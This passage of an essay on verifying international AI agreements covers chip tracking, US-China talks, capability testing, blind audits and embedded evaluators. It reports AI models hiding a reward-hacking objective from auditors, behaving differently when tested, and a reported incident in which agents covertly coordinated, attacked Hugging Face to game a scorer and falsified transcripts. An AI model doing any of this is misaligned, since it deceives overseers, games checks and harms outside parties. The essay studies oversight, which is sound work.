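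Their estimates give a size limit rather than a probability. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. By the figures above, a site at that limit could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under ten months. Smaller sites are harder to distinguish from other buildings, and there are many more buildings of that size to check.

Public records reveal more about who owns chips than about where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a catalogue, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, that locates data centres holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips. The catalogue was meant to cover only large sites, so a full search would find more. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the chips to specific companies and attribute another 1.1 million to China. Of the remaining 3.4 million,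 hundreds of thousands or more have no known owner. Most of these unidentified owners are probably honest, but 100,000 chips would be enough for ten clusters of 10,000.

If inspectors could track every new chip from the factory, they would have to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Any chips they missed would become more useful as training methods improved, whereas a hidden kilogram of enriched uranium always supplies the same fraction of a bomb. If training became three times as efficient each year, then two years from now 1,000 hidden chips could do what takes 9,000 today, assuming none had broken down.

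People may reveal covert projects that satellites miss. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, one group of which deals with covert projects. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of small sites, each visited by technicians, and that its organisers could never be sure that no technician would report it.

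The organisers do not need to be sure, however. Suppose there are 20,000 sites with one technician for every ten, so that 2,000 people know enough to talk, and the project lasts two years. The chance of a disclosure is 1.6 per cent at the lower of Grimes's leak rates and 62 per cent at the higher. The technicians MIRI describes might also believe they were maintaining ordinary servers, in which case fewer would know enough to talk. Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers could raise the chance of a disclosure. But a project that needed only 280 chips in one building might employ 20 people, and the chance over two years would then be about 1 per cent even at the higher rate.

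Inspectors could add to these chances with challenge inspections, which MIRI's plan includes. But as at Tarmiya, somebody would first have to give them a reason to choose the building.

### What governments have agreed so far

No government has accepted any of these inspections. The United States and China held official talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time of the talks, later said that Chinese officials see American proposals to restrict a capability "as being a trap". The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

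Talks revived in 2026, after the American company Anthropic developed Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed the US and Chinese governments. In July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to amodo in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*.

In September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The main difference is that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither mentions inspections or limits on computing power.

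The incident channel depends on each side reporting its own problems. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which are serious enough to pass on. He thought a likely case would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. The channel could calm a crisis, but it would not reveal an undeclared training run. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the general point that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

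The November meetings added little that anyone could check. Before leaving for China, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's vaguer account mentioned keeping AI under human control but included no limits on military systems, and neither side published rules or a way to check them, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

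On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not say what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The United States controls computing power to compete with China. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Export controls keep chips concentrated in fewer countries, which Scher and Thiergart think would make verification easier. But the controls also give China a reason to suspect that an American inspector counting its chips is really measuring how well the controls work. They give China a reason to build its own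 chip industry too, which outsiders would find harder to monitor.

Outside checks have advanced further within the United States. On 3 December the White House said that six American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of their models (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The companies made this commitment to the US government under an accord that does not include China.

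## Testing AI systems for capabilities nobody has specified

Chip counts and power records can show how much computing went into an AI model, but finding out what the model can do requires testing it. Developers and governments use dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a specified harmful thing. These evaluations are therefore hard to use to find an ability nobody has thought of.

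### Tests that work like a schedule

Testers begin with a threat, such as someone using a model to break into well-protected computers. They divide it into tasks they can score, give the tasks to the model, and compare its results with those of human experts or earlier models. The developer has usually decided in advance which results call for stronger safeguards.

In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes ran their first joint evaluation, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 90 per cent of the hacking tasks meant for non-experts but 36 per cent of those at apprentice level, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. Models have since become much better at hacking, but testers still examine much the same subjects. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities, covers biological, chemical and cyber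 threats and AI that improves itself. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for compulsory outside tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*).

These lists have the same weakness as the chemical schedules: a model could pass every test and still have a dangerous ability that isn't listed. Evaluators can often test for a result without specifying the method, though they still have to decide which results to test for. If a model makes a computer run a forbidden command, testers know it has broken in, even if nobody has seen the technique before. Dust samples give nuclear inspectors the same advantage.

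In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check independently. They argue that no comparable method exists for detecting harm from AI before it happens. Researchers can partly trace how a model produces an answer, but not yet well enough to convince all their colleagues, let alone a rival government.

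### Failing a test and lacking an ability

Testers can confirm that a model has a dangerous ability if it completes a task that requires it, but they can't rule the ability out if the model fails, because it may only have needed better tools or more attempts. In a 2024 evaluation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than human experts on biology questions, but beat them in some cases once testers gave it specialised software.

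Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in 200 attempts, and each attempt is independent. Testers who try 50 times will see nothing but failures 78 per cent of the time. An attacker who can afford 1,000 attempts will succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.995^1,000 ≈ 99 per cent

A model may also behave differently when its situation looks like a test. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers in 2025 that it thought they were testing it, and showed such awareness in about 13 per cent of automated tests (G4Media's *„Cred că mă testați”*). If a model is more cautious when it appears to be tested, testers will underestimate the harm it could do elsewhere.

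On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had not yet shown that Astra could do either, but Astra's results were too good to assume that it could not. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

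OpenAI had stronger evidence 25 days later. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra also did well on that test, and while taking it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

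OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September. It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), but at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI could act on an uncertain result because it had named cyber attacks as a danger in 2023 and defined what would count as critical. Companies cannot rule out abilities missing from their lists either, but they have no thresholds for those abilities and so nothing to announce. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results itself.

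### Auditors who are not told what to find

In a blind audit, one group of researchers gives a model a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, which was run at Anthropic. The researchers first trained a model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One document claimed that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate.

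The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting many of these biases, until it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate did not belong. It also exploited biases that this second stage of training had left out, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a set of habits. Finally, the researchers trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

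Four teams had three days to investigate. Three could examine the model's parameters and search its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find it.

The result suggests that auditors need access to the inside of a model, but four teams are too few to establish this. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the team with the least access would still have had a one in four chance of being the one that failed. The successful teams also had an unusually helpful clue, since the training data included documents describing the biases the model had learned to exploit.

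Later in 2025, Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic gave the same problem to AI agents, which use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden objective 13 per cent of the time, while a system that combined the findings of many agents found it 42 per cent of the time. If ten independent attempts each had a 13 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75 per cent of the time, but somebody would still have to recognise which answer was correct.

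*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as excessive deference to users or a secret loyalty to one country. None of the models discloses its behaviour when asked. The automated investigator's most effective tools used other AI models to write a wide variety of prompts. The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. It did better with models trained on documents describing the behaviour than with models trained on examples of it, and worse with models trained more thoroughly not to disclose it.

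Some hidden behaviours appear only in a particular context, so auditors may never send the prompt that triggers them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests a way to reveal these behaviours without finding that prompt, by retraining a limited set of the model's parameters on a few fixed examples. In controlled experiments, this brought out hidden behaviours without using the trigger, and with examples that did not closely match the behaviours. Nobody has yet properly compared the method with other kinds of audit.

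### What a planted flaw cannot show

Planting flaws in a model lets researchers measure how often auditors find them, which is impossible with flaws nobody knows about. Software engineers have long used the same idea to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. Suppose auditors find 7 of 14 planted flaws, along with 3 that nobody planted. The estimate of how many unplanted flaws remain depends on how hard they are to find compared with planted ones, which the experiment cannot show. If both kinds are equally easy to find, there were about 6 unplanted flaws and 3 remain. If auditors are one-fifth as likely to find an unplanted flaw as a planted one, there were about 30 and 27 remain.

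AuditBench gives a reason to doubt that planted flaws and accidental ones are equally easy to find, because its results depended on how the flaws were planted. Nobody knows which of the planting methods, if any, produces flaws like those that arise in ordinary training.

Researchers can also plant only what they have thought of. The auditors know that something has been planted, so they keep looking until they find it or run out of time. Auditors of an ordinary model have to decide when to stop and whether an odd result is dangerous.

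Most of these experiments also plant tendencies, such as flattering users, which can appear in conversation. A dangerous ability, such as designing a better centrifuge, may appear only when somebody sets the right task, so an auditor who asks the model about unrelated subjects could miss it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an OpenAI test for a known danger revealed a behaviour that it was not designed to measure. The test measured how well tens of thousands of AI agents could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

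These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR found that many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. These agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The test would have scored each agent on hacking but not on organising a group.

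Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. Because the transcripts were very long, the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable.

The records were also incomplete, and the agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. At first, the investigators thought a word in the messages referred to a project phase. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. A single short inspection might have left that mistake in the report.

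OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report before publication. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except in the cases the report points out. METR took no payment for the work but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

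The investigation reconstructed what happened, but it did not cover earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's plans to prevent another attack. METR had proposed in July that outside investigators also trace such behaviour to its causes in training, a process that could take weeks or months (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the same access and independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes.

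A court may also be able to demand records that METR could only request. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). No court has yet tested this allegation.

After the July incident, OpenAI built a test for the unexpected behaviour. It gave models very hard or impossible tasks in a simulation and recorded whether they attacked the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI published the results within two months of the incident, much faster than states listed the Novichok agents, but both responses came only after the harm had happened. If Astra behaves better when a situation looks like a test, its result may also understate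 the risk.

### Outside evaluators inside laboratories

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outsiders ongoing access like that of employees. The team would check the company's safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared the team to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whatever its competitors did.

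Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied only that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this did not commit him to any specific policy. The later White House accord also committed xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia to independent evaluations (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*), but did not specify this kind of access for them.

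Anthropic began hosting six people from METR in October. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In November, OpenAI signed agreements for embedded assessments with METR and three other organisations (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). One of the three, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months.

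Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to assess its security and, if the service could influence public opinion, to register with the authorities. Models that a company develops but does not offer to the public are exempt. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, mostly concerning illegal, discriminatory or politically forbidden content. The company or a tester it hires puts at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. In 2025 a non-binding Chinese framework also named loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as risks.

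| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | China's rules for public services |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuing | Four months | Before public release |
| What the examiner sees | Roughly what internal risk teams see | Selected models, training data and flagged behaviour | Mainly training data and the model's answers |
| Main limits | No customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Set questions, and prior approval for most talks with staff | No duty to test unreleased models |
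| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Public reports, which may explain the limits | Authorities list registered services |

The evaluators at Anthropic are the most likely of these to notice something unforeseen, because they can follow up an odd result during training and ask the people who produced it. For the same reason, the consultants of 1946 expected engineers working alongside national scientists to learn more than visiting inspectors would. But Amodei has also described a narrower job for evaluators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they can check whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. That check would test whether the company's declarations are correct, but not whether they are complete.

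OpenAI hopes its assessors will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", but it gives them fairly specific tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, all about whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce, another assessor, has a task closer to finding unforeseen failures, because it will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave.

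Critics doubt that this is the access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat and that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but thinks OpenAI has retreated from its pledge.

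Secrecy is a problem at both companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. Reuters reports that both companies had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. But METR cannot see the model's architecture, which might explain an unexpected ability.

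Companies also have to trust the evaluators' own security. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

The companies choose their evaluators, which makes it harder for outsiders to trust the results. Anthropic's criteria exclude organisations that own shares in the company they evaluate. METR also had commitments of about $71 million from funders in the six months to August 2026, so it needs the companies' money less, but it still needs their permission to enter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes including embedded evaluators in legislation, which could make it harder for a company to send them away.

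Even with full access, a small team can read only part of what a company produces. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." If each of the 1,300 transcripts in the Hugging Face case took one working day to read, six people would need 217 working days, or most of a year, to read the records of that one incident.

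### When AI does the research

AI could also help researchers find a new weapon, or a way to reach a known capability with less computing power. Someone would need a laboratory to make the toxic molecules that Urbina and colleagues' software proposed, but a better way of training AI may leave no trace outside a data centre.

In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR gave AI agents and human experts seven tasks in AI research engineering. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the second result is weak evidence of what they can do now.

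In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, had found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models. This cut their training time by 1 per cent. Reducing the time to a third would take about 110 improvements of that size, but each one would slightly weaken any agreement based on a fixed compute limit.

Amodei claims that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. He knows more about this work than most outsiders, but he also runs a company that sells AI. Users can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards thought it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The trial used older tools, so it does not refute Amodei's claim, but it is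 a reason to measure AI's effect rather than rely on people's impressions.

It is still conjecture that AI will soon run a whole research programme without people, or discover a kind of weapon nobody has imagined. The Hugging Face incident provides some evidence about how AI might organise such a programme. For several days, hundreds of agents divided up work that nobody had assigned them, and achieved things none could have achieved alone. But they were trying to cheat on a test, which may be much easier than making a scientific discovery.

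Automation would also make it less likely that an insider exposes a secret project. At the higher of Grimes's leak rates, a project that employed 1,000 people for five years would have about a 71 per cent chance of being disclosed. If AI agents allowed 100 people to finish the same work in six months, the chance would fall to about 1 per cent.

The agents would leave records of their own, as they did at OpenAI, but inspectors could use these only if they found the project before its owners deleted the records. An agent might also report what it was doing. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had emailed the press or the authorities in some tests where it was told to act boldly and given evidence of serious wrongdoing. A government running a secret weapons project would presumably train its agents not to do this and cut them off from email.

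### The vulnerable world argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has asked what would happen if research produced a weapon that almost anyone could make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

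Bostrom's main example is a world in which people could make nuclear bombs from ordinary materials. Nuclear bombs turned out to need uranium that is hard to enrich, but nobody knew that before scientists investigated. If sand had been enough, governments would have had no scarce material to control. He argues that such a technology would probably destroy civilisation unless states were far better able to prevent crime and cooperate worldwide. He thinks nobody can be confident that no such technology remains to be discovered, though he does not claim to know that one does.

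Automated research would draw balls faster. Suppose one discovery in 10,000 is a black ball. At 100 discoveries a year, the chance of drawing one within ten years would be 10 per cent, and at 1,000 a year it would be 63 per cent.

Critics object to the assumption that the chance stays the same with every draw. The physicist David Deutsch, for example, argues that new knowledge also protects people from danger. A vaccine or a software fix can make a later discovery harmless, so faster research could make the world safer. Whether it does depends partly on which discoveries come first, and Bostrom himself recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones.

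Others object more to the remedy. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. He acknowledges that a tyrant could use such a system to stay in power. The economist Robin Hanson warned in 2018 that a world government could doom everyone through a single mistake, whereas separate states might make different choices.

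Even total surveillance would work only once somebody knew what the dangerous activity looked like. If Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had worn the surveillance devices Bostrom described when they discovered fission, officials would have seen two chemists puzzled to find barium in a sample of uranium.
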